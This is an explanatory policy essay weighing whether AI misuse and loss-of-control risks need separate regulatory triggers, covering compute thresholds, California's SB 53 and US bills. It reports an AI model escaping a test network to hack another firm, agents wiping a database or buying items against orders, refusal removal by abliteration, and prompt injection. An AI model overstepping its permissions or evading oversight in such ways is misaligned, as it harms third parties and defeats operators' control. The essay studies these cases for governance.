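# Whether AI misuse and loss of control need different regulatory triggers

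## Misuse, loss of control and what a regulatory trigger does

Laws and company policies on the most capable AI models mainly address two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person may use a model to do great harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. The other is loss of control, in which a model may act harmfully without anyone asking it to, against the wishes of the people who run it. A rule on either danger needs a trigger, a condition that brings a duty or a power into effect when a developer, a model or an event meets it. Some triggers are based on the amount of computing used to train a model, and others on what the model can do or on harm that has already happened. Whether one trigger can serve for both dangers remains an open question.

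Two imaginary events show how the dangers differ. In one, a company releases a model to the public, and a man with some laboratory training and a grudge spends several weeks asking it how to grow and handle a dangerous pathogen. The answers get him past steps where he would otherwise have failed. In the other, a company runs a hacking exercise on a model it has not released, inside a network with no route to the outside world. The model finds a flaw in the network, reaches the internet and breaks into the servers of an unrelated firm, because a file there would help it finish the exercise. The developer finds out when the firm calls. (Something like this happened in July 2026, when a model under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*, reported.)

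The pathogen case is misuse. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause serious harm. The model's contribution is usually measured as uplift, which is how much the model raises the person's chance of success compared with working without it. The intrusion belongs under loss-of-control risk, the risk that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer and operator in ways they cannot readily stop or correct. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, makes much the same distinction, placing cyberattacks and biological weapons under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions".

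### How much control has to go

Definitions of loss of control often differ so much that a legal duty triggered by the phrase alone could apply every week or never. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, happens whenever an agent ignores an instruction. The Korean internet company NAVER, whose safety policy also divides the dangers into loss of control and misuse, uses the most extreme definition of the three. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), NAVER takes loss of control to mean severe disempowerment of the human species.

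Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished three degrees of loss of control in a playbook published in November 2025. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They derived the three degrees by placing each of these scenarios by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun).

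Deviation is harm that is small and easy to contain, below about $1.4 billion. A 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it did at least $1 billion of harm, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. Their examples are a coding agent that wiped a production database despite orders to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which bought a product for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest one. Bounded loss of control is severe damage that people can still contain, though not easily. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until staff take the systems offline. Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Of the 12 scenarios, eight were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. Stix and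 colleagues conclude that Deviation falls short of loss of control proper.

By that standard, the imaginary intrusion is a Deviation unless it did billions of dollars in damage. But the $1.4 billion line reflects how scenario writers use a phrase, and regulators may have good reason to set theirs lower. Stix and colleagues accept that some Deviations may be early warnings of worse. Their chart also has a flaw. Because they lacked data on persistence, they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, so the two always match. A model that copied itself to servers in ten countries and then did nothing would be very persistent but cause almost no economic damage, and the chart cannot show that combination. The degrees are still useful for deciding on triggers, because Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, holds that each degree calls for different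 legal obligations. On that view, loss of control alone would need more than one trigger.

### The jobs of a trigger

Regulatory triggers do three jobs. A coverage trigger determines which developers or models a law applies to. An action trigger imposes a requirement on a model the law already covers, such as a safeguard, a test, a pause or compliance with a government order. An incident trigger applies after an event and usually requires a report. One statute can contain all three, and whether misuse and loss of control need separate triggers may depend on the type of trigger. For example, a lawmaker could use one coverage trigger for both risks but write separate action triggers.

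A trigger's metric is a separate choice from its job. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A capability threshold describes a level of ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, at which stronger measures apply. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals doing a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

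Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, because it is easy to measure and forecast but a poor guide to danger. The EU AI Act uses it this way, with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They argue that capability thresholds should determine when a developer has to add safeguards. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for that decision, but estimates of AI risk are too unreliable, so for now risk thresholds should mainly help decide where to set the capability thresholds.

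Company policies mostly follow an "if-then" pattern, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains. If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, the developer must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough before it deploys the model or trains it further. The Forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, apply this rule to weapons and cyberattacks. Several also apply it to autonomous behaviour, which, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, has no history to draw on.

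A trigger can bite at any of five points in a model's life.

| Point | A condition that could apply | Which risk is live |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer plans a run above a set amount of compute | Neither, since the model does not exist yet |
| First internal use | Staff, or the developer's own agents, start working with the model | Loss of control; misuse only by an insider or a thief |
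| Release | Customers get access, or anyone can download the weights | Both |
| In use | The model gains new tools or permissions, or monitoring turns up abuse | Both |
| After harm | An intrusion, a death, a loss above a set sum | Both, and the cause may be unclear |

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all address that period in some way. Other rules apply only to external deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies a practical difficulty: internal use, unlike a release, produces no signals that outsiders can observe. Whether the EU AI Act itself covers internal use at all is among the hardest questions, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

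### Why the risks might need separate triggers

Misuse requires someone who intends harm and has access to the model. Before a model is released, that person must be an employee or a thief. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) identifies theft as a route to catastrophic misuse of unreleased models. It notes that the capabilities of the newest models, and therefore the damage a thief could do, are especially hard to assess.

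Release changes the numbers at once. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. They work this out with and without AI, and the difference is the harm the model adds. Suppose that without the model there are 200 attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If the model brings this to 300 attempts and a 2% success rate, the figure becomes $300 million, and the model has added $200 million. Anterola and colleagues then scale the added harm by the form of release. Access for the general public through the developer's own servers counts as 1. Access for vetted customers counts as less than 1. Downloadable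 weights can count as more, because anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. These dollar figures are made up, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own inputs as illustrative, but the structure shows where a misuse trigger has most to do. Very little in the sum moves until outsiders get access.

The formula has no obvious counterpart for loss of control, because there is no attacker to count. The closest equivalent to an attempt is a task in which the model has both an opportunity to overstep and some tendency to do so. A developer's internal use can produce many such tasks before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the premise that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that some pathways to loss of control begin there. A trigger that applies only at release would miss the hypothetical intrusion.

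A regulator would also have to measure different things for the two risks. For misuse, the main questions are whether the model can help someone do harm and whether its safeguards hold. Loss of control also depends on propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way when it is able to. *SysAdmin* (2026) states that an AI system would need both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. Two models with equal hacking skill could therefore pose the same misuse risk but very different risks of breaking out of a test. Some evidence supports this. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, scored 13 models on motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, and found that capability alone did not explain the differences in risk. However, they measured failures in contained simulations,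 and propensity is also hard to measure because models often recognise when they are being tested.

Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, the setting in which the system runs. The relevant features are how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the model can reach and what its operator authorises it to do. All of these can change without retraining. A model that passed its tests in March with no internet access may have an administrator's password by June, and a trigger based on training compute or on the March results would not reflect the change. Stix and colleagues recommend acting on the setting first, partly because researchers have not agreed on which capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control, or at what level.

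Misuse and loss of control also need different safeguards. A developer can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse, vetting customers, watching accounts for abuse and securing the weights. A filter on questions about pathogens does not restrain an in-house agent with too many permissions. To restrain the agent, the developer needs to limit its credentials, monitor its actions closely and have a working way to shut it down.

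Evidence on loss of control is thin, and evidence on misuse is uneven. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak plausibility for loss of control so far, and attributed this to immature evaluation methods rather than to low risk. On misuse, Anterola and colleagues could draw on breach reports and hacking trials for cyberattacks. They declined to give a number for biological weapons, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that no one can check an estimate against events. If differences in evidence are the reason for splitting triggers, the split might belong between cyberattacks and everything else.

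### Why one trigger might do for both

Misuse and loss of control depend on many of the same abilities. A model that can find software flaws for a criminal can also find them unprompted, and Huang and colleagues list skill at cyberattacks and weapons-related tasks among the factors that contribute to loss of control. Anterola and colleagues expect that automated AI research would worsen both misuse, because defences would lag behind each new model, and loss of control, because developers would understand their models less well. A trigger based on general ability would cover a model that is dangerous on either count. It would not specify which safeguards the developer should add, so the case for a shared trigger is stronger for deciding which models to regulate than for deciding what developers must do.

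Many harms also involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a user tells an agent to find out what a competitor charges, and the agent breaks into the competitor's sales database. The user may not have cared how the agent got the prices, but the agent went beyond its instructions. Or suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page starts working against its own user. The attacker has misused the agent, and the user has lost control of it. Bengio and colleagues add that someone might deliberately build or instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Separate triggers would force a regulator to decide whether to treat such an event as misuse or as loss of control.

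After harm occurs, misuse and loss of control can be hard to tell apart. The 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues charted include two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a cybersecurity incident, all of which a human attacker could also cause. A firm that finds an intruding AI agent in its servers does not know on the first day whether a criminal sent it. If the duty to report depended on the answer, it would apply only after the investigation, when a report is much less useful. This seems a good reason to define incident triggers by what happened and determine the cause later.

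Extra triggers cost money because each needs a definition, a test and someone qualified to judge the result. Each boundary between two triggers can also lead to legal disputes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists strategic misclassification among the unsolved problems of schemes that sort AI systems into classes. If a finding of misuse risk delays a release but a finding of loss-of-control risk means only an internal audit, a developer will prefer to describe a doubtful result as loss-of-control risk.

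In principle, misuse and loss of control could share a risk threshold as their trigger and still be treated as distinct risks. Koessler and colleagues point out that such thresholds can use the same units, deaths or dollars, for quite different dangers, so a regulator could set one limit for all of them. That limit would apply whether a person or a model caused the harm. But it requires a risk estimate for both misuse and loss of control, and for now that requirement can't be met. Anterola and colleagues base their misuse thresholds on expected harm, but they abandoned that approach for automated AI research because they had no precedent from which to model the harm. They instead proposed a threshold based on the speed of AI progress, which a model would cross if it caused progress to run at five or more times its usual rate for at least three months.

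## Compute thresholds as a common trigger

The US was the first government to adopt a compute trigger, and it set a separate threshold for one kind of misuse. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the US government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letters of DNA or the amino acids in proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

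The general compute threshold covered both misuse and loss of control. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, recounts that the order listed three dangers: helping non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The biological threshold covered only misuse. A model trained only on protein sequences might help someone design a toxin, but it can hardly deceive the people running it.

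President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies still sets a lower threshold for biological data. The rule, which Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe in *Beyond FLOPs*, bans certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological. Its biological threshold is therefore ten times below its general one, whereas the order's was a thousand times below. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, point out that neither the American nor the European regulators explained how they chose their numbers.

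### The lines in force and proposed

| Rule | Compute line | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None on revenue or cost |
| Treasury investment rule (since January 2025) | 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for biological data; notification from 10²³ | Applies to US investors, not to developers' safety practices |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ | Developers can contest the classification, and the European Commission can add models below the line |
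| California's SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Compute cost above $100 million; also covers models distilled from ones that meet both tests |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
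| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None in operations | Compute worth over $100 million at cloud prices, and at least $500 million in yearly revenue from the technology |

The two bills date from July 2026 and are before the U.S. House of Representatives. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set national rules for the most advanced models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to be able to shut their systems down on a government order. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it in the current lame-duck session, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

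None of the five safety laws and bills sets a separate compute threshold for biological models. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk to include help with weapons, crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control, and it uses one compute threshold for all of them. It covers only foundation models, which it defines as models with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. California's definition has the same three conditions. A model trained only on proteins could use 10²⁷ operations and still fall outside both definitions.

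Several rules also use dollar thresholds, and the amount of compute these correspond to changes with chip prices. The technical report *Thomson* (2026), on a family of language models, puts 4.6 × 10²³ operations at about 88,000 hours of work for one Nvidia B200 chip. If that chip rents for $4 an hour, $100 million buys 25 million hours, or about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is close to the American compute threshold. If the price halves, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations costs only about $77 million. At that price, neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor New York's law covers the model, although it is no less capable than before.

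Revenue tests spare small companies the cost of compliance, and they make some sense for misuse, since a company with large sales usually has many users. They make less sense for loss of control. A company that spent $20 billion on research and sold nothing would not count as "large" under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test.

### Counting the operations

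A developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training software works out how to adjust the parameter.

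A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is about this size, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵. To reach 10²⁶, the 400-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

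Biological models are much smaller. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with about 10²⁴ operations. That is ten times the 2023 order's threshold for biological models, but a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the general American one. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and found none in biology.

In newer "mixture of experts" models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N in the formula should count only the parameters that a token uses. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, needs 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. It falls below the EU threshold, although the smaller model in the first example is well above it.

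Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* does this for each training stage and gets a total of 4.6 × 10²³ for its larger model. Even if every chip had run at full speed, the total would have been 7.1 × 10²³, so its developers conclude that the stricter EU duties do not apply. But further pre-training and one stage of reinforcement learning make up 85% of the total, which suggests that it leaves out the compute used to train the model they started from.

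The American texts address such inherited compute. In Counsel Stack's copy, SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words. A base model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would cross the threshold if its developer added 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. It is harder to classify a second company that adds a little training to someone else's model. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which seems to exclude that company. The federal bill's definition is less clear.

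### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers favor compute thresholds mainly because they can apply them before a model is trained. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges that regulating by capability or risk would be more direct, but notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Because a company must book chips months ahead, it knows before training whether it will exceed a compute threshold, and a regulator can later check the reported compute against bills and hardware records. In practice, regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical system for verifying reported compute in the EU, the US or the UK.

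Compute also tracks general ability fairly well. As developers add compute, data and parameters together, a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve, a relationship known as a scaling law. Performance on particular tasks improves less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic, at which early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²², when scores jumped. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying skill improves gradually. The dispute may not matter much to a regulator, since a weapon design that is almost right is very different from one that works.

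Epoch AI has in effect tested how closely training compute tracks benchmark scores. When a developer had published no training details, Epoch estimated the model's compute from its scores. It checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The relationship is strong across numbers that span many powers of ten, but too weak to show reliably which side of a legal threshold a nearby model falls on. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵.

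This link to general ability is the best argument for compute as a common trigger. Compute is a much weaker indicator of a given model's danger from either misuse or loss of control, and it misses different factors for each.

### Where misuse escapes the count

A person who wants to cause harm may need help with only one task, and a model can be good at one task without being large. This was the reasoning behind the 10²³ threshold. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised the same problem when he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

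A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data solves only part of this problem. It would cover ESM3, whether or not ESM3 is dangerous, but would miss a small general language model fine-tuned on virology papers, because biological sequences would make up little of that model's training data. There is no obvious equivalent for cyberattacks. The relevant training data is computer code, which nearly every general model learns from, so a lower threshold for models trained on code would cover much of the industry.

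General models also need less compute over time to reach the same level of ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, after three years, or four doublings, a developer can match an old model with a sixteenth of the compute. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ by late 2026, which is below even the EU line. The true rate may be faster or slower, and it surely varies by task. But the trend is bad for misuse, because instructions for growing a pathogen are just as dangerous when they come from a model trained with less compute.

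Distillation is a quicker way to stay below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model acquires much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the compute. New York's law covers models distilled from those above its thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's law does not address distillation, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model also omits it.

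Open weights cause a different problem. A compute threshold can cover a large open model when its developer trains it, but the training compute is the same whether or not the developer publishes the weights. For misuse, that choice can matter more than another doubling of compute. Removing the safeguards from downloaded weights also takes almost no compute. *Thomson*'s accounts include a trial of "abliteration", a technique for suppressing a model's refusals. It ran on eight chips for 15 minutes and used about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one twenty-millionth of the American threshold. Any fine-tuning threshold low enough to catch that would also catch students' coursework.

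### Where loss of control escapes the count

Small specialised models matter much less for loss of control than for misuse. To escape its developer's control, a system needs broad ability, including the ability to plan, write code and understand the people watching it. Training compute is a reasonable guide to such ability, so a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP probably misses fewer of the relevant models than it does for misuse. Such a threshold is weaker at accounting for what happens to a model after its main training run.

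Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, affects what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. The American texts correctly include its operations in the compute total. But that total is the same whether the developer rewarded honest work or accidentally rewarded cheating on the tests, so no compute threshold can measure the resulting difference in what the model tends to do.

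Inference compute, the computing a model uses when it answers, can substitute for training compute. A developer can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that uses heavy inference. The paper points out that the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and the 2023 order's 10²⁶ threshold both ignore inference. Giving a model of modest ability memory, a web browser and permission to run programs similarly makes it a more capable agent.

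These changes also help criminals, but a cybercriminal has to pay for the extra inference and build the tools, and a company selling access may notice the unusual usage. The developer can run its own model with no cap on inference and with wide permissions before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

The largest gap may be the number of copies, because a threshold for the training run applies equally to a company that runs ten copies and one that runs 10,000. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, a third of what it takes to train on one. The compute that trained the 400-billion-parameter model could therefore produce 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. If training took 90 days, the same chips could generate nearly 6 million tokens per second, enough for more than 100,000 copies writing 50 tokens per second each. Real chips are less efficient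 at generating text than at training, so the true figure might be ten times lower, which would still be 10,000 copies on one company's hardware.

Another provision of the 2023 order came closer to measuring this. As Ansari's hardware paper describes, it applied to cloud companies with computing clusters that had very fast internal networks and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A capacity threshold covers the hardware whether it is training one model or running thousands of copies of another, but it doesn't measure what the copies are doing.

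Compute thresholds have one advantage for loss of control because they do not depend on a model's release. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, so a developer is covered from the start even if only its own staff use the model. The AI Kill Switch Act lacks this advantage because it applies only to companies that offer their technology to third parties. A developer that used its model purely in-house would be exempt, even though the bill is mostly about systems that resist control. The bill's wording does not make clear whether it would cover an unreleased model at a company that already sells a qualifying one.

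### A filter or a poor proxy

Most defenders of compute thresholds want to use them only as the first filter that Koessler and colleagues describe. Under the approach in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, developers of models above the threshold would report on them and test their capabilities, and the results would determine what happens next. Koessler also argued for this limited role in a 2024 paper with Lennart Heim.

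Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is the best-known critic of compute thresholds. According to Ansari, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and not always upward, and that thresholds ignore how much of a model's ability comes from the way people use it. Ansari agrees with much of this but would still keep compute as a first screen. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that any threshold set in operations will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also worry that developers will stop just short of a threshold and so skip fine-tuning that would have made a model safer. This could happen to a company at 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations, especially since safety training counts towards the total, but it seems unlikely to hold back the largest developers, who passed the threshold long ago.

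The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and mostly about how serious each kind of mistake is. The filter argument deals well with harmless models above the line. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed above 10²⁵ FLOP, three were video generators, which no one expects to build a pathogen or escape from a server. If being above the line means only some extra tests, little is lost. The argument deals less well with dangerous models below the line, because no one examines them. There may be few of these so far that pose a risk of loss of control, but critics expect the danger of misuse to come from cheap, specialised models, so Hooker's objection has more force for misuse.

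A regulator can correct some of these misses if the law allows it to add models individually. The European Commission has that power for models below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. But the Commission would still have to find out about a company's small but dangerous model, which is the problem the automatic threshold was meant to solve.

### Covering the company instead

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The trigger could be, for example, how much a company spends on AI research and development. Researchers call this entity-based regulation.

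A company-level rule fits loss of control well. The danger depends on how a company trains its models, what access it gives them, how many it runs and who monitors them, and none of these is a property of a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for audits. It calls for auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models, partly because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer. A company-level rule also avoids having to decide when a fine-tuned model becomes a new one.

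A spending test fits misuse less well. A start-up with 30 employees and a very good virus-design model would spend far too little to qualify. So would a group that downloads an open model and republishes it without safeguards. The test could also cover a large company whose AI work is all in advertising, unless the law adds a test for the kind of model the company builds.

American legislators have combined compute-based and entity-based rules. California's law and the FRONTIER Act use compute to identify the models and the company's size to decide how much it must do. The federal bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so a company that trained many models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations could easily spend billions. It would still owe nothing under the bill because it would never have trained a frontier model, though a purely entity-based rule would cover it.

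### How many models, and which way the line moves

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, and left out another 22 that might have exceeded it. It gave compute estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two of these were above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶.

That picture has probably changed a great deal since. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research group GovAI, projects 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. These totals depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek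 made R1 by training V3 further, but a regulator might count two. At least 324 models of all kinds were already above the old biological threshold of 10²³ in May 2025.

A regulator with 200 models to examine will want to raise the threshold. Ansari's hardware paper cites researchers who recommend raising the EU's to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly. Improving algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold instead, since a given ability takes less compute each year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to plan for changes to the metric as well as the number. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027.

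Under the FRONTIER Act, an official in the Commerce Department would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The same clause directs the official to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to take better algorithms into account. If better algorithms made models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations dangerous, the official could not lower the compute threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to pass a new law. The AI Kill Switch Act is more flexible. Its definitions would come up for revision every year, and the factors to weigh include biological and cyber capabilities and how a developer makes its weights available. An agency could use that power to restore a lower threshold for biological models.

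A compute threshold that only rises suits loss of control better than misuse. The systems most likely to outmanoeuvre their developers are probably the newest and most capable, and a rising threshold would still cover them. Misuse depends more on whether a model can help with a particular weapon at all. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train such a model today, they will still be enough after the threshold has risen to 10²⁷, and by then many more people will be able to afford them.

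## California's SB 53 and the July 2026 OpenAI intrusion

California's compute threshold, like most of the rest of its law, covers misuse and loss of control together. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, and was the first state law of its kind. The law itself sets the compute and revenue tests that trigger coverage and lists the incidents that developers must report to the state. It leaves the action triggers to large developers, which must publish their own capability thresholds, describe the corresponding safeguards, and comply with what they publish. Six months after the law took effect, models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and the law probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

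### One definition for both risks

The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The law has a single definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things.

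The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is plainly misuse. Help with a conventional bomb does not count, no matter how many people the bomb kills.

The second is a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, where the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This covers both misuse and loss of control. A thief could direct an agent to attack a bank and leave it unsupervised, or an agent could go after the bank's records on its own during an unrelated task. Because the clause depends on whether anyone was supervising, nobody has to establish who started the attack.

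The supervision test leaves out a lot of ordinary misuse, though. In July 2025 the bill still covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. The enacted version no longer covers assistance, so a hacker who works alongside a model and checks each step seems to fall outside the definition, whatever the damage. This is a realistic way to work. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recalls a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude carried out most of the operations while people directed and oversaw it. If a campaign run that way shut down a power grid and killed 60 people, lawyers would have to argue about whether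 the supervision was "meaningful".

The third, evading the control of the developer or the user, is loss of control. The law defines neither "evading" nor "control". Because this provision includes users, it covers an agent that gets around a customer's restrictions even if its developer could still shut it down. The harm threshold excludes nearly all such cases, since an agent that wipes a customer's database against orders rarely does $1 billion of damage.

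That bar is the same for all three clauses, but the words "single incident" matter most for misuse. The July draft counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a gang uses unsupervised agents to steal $50 million from each of 40 banks over a year, for a total of $2 billion. The July wording would probably have covered this as one scheme, but the enacted wording covers it only if the 40 thefts can count as one incident. The bill's coverage of deaths widened instead, as the threshold fell from more than 100 to more than 50.

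### Provisions that serve one risk

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model gives out if people can find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion is a rule about uplift, so it is relevant only to misuse. The same committee's *SB 53* analysis of September 11, 2025, links the law's scope to advice from Governor Newsom's working group on frontier AI, which wanted lawmakers to consider the risks foundation models add to those of older technology such as search engines.

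The exclusion is easy to apply to a recipe that a model copies from a textbook, but harder to apply when the model has collected scattered facts from 30 papers and put them in working order. The September analysis treats that kind of synthesis as what sets frontier models apart from search engines. This suggests that the exclusion should not protect it, but the statute does not settle the point. Loss of control has no similar exclusion, so if a model breaks into a server through a well-known flaw, it makes no difference that the flaw was already described online.

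The provisions on internal use mostly address loss of control. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Few people can misuse a model before its release, so these summaries are useful mainly for reporting on the model's own behaviour.

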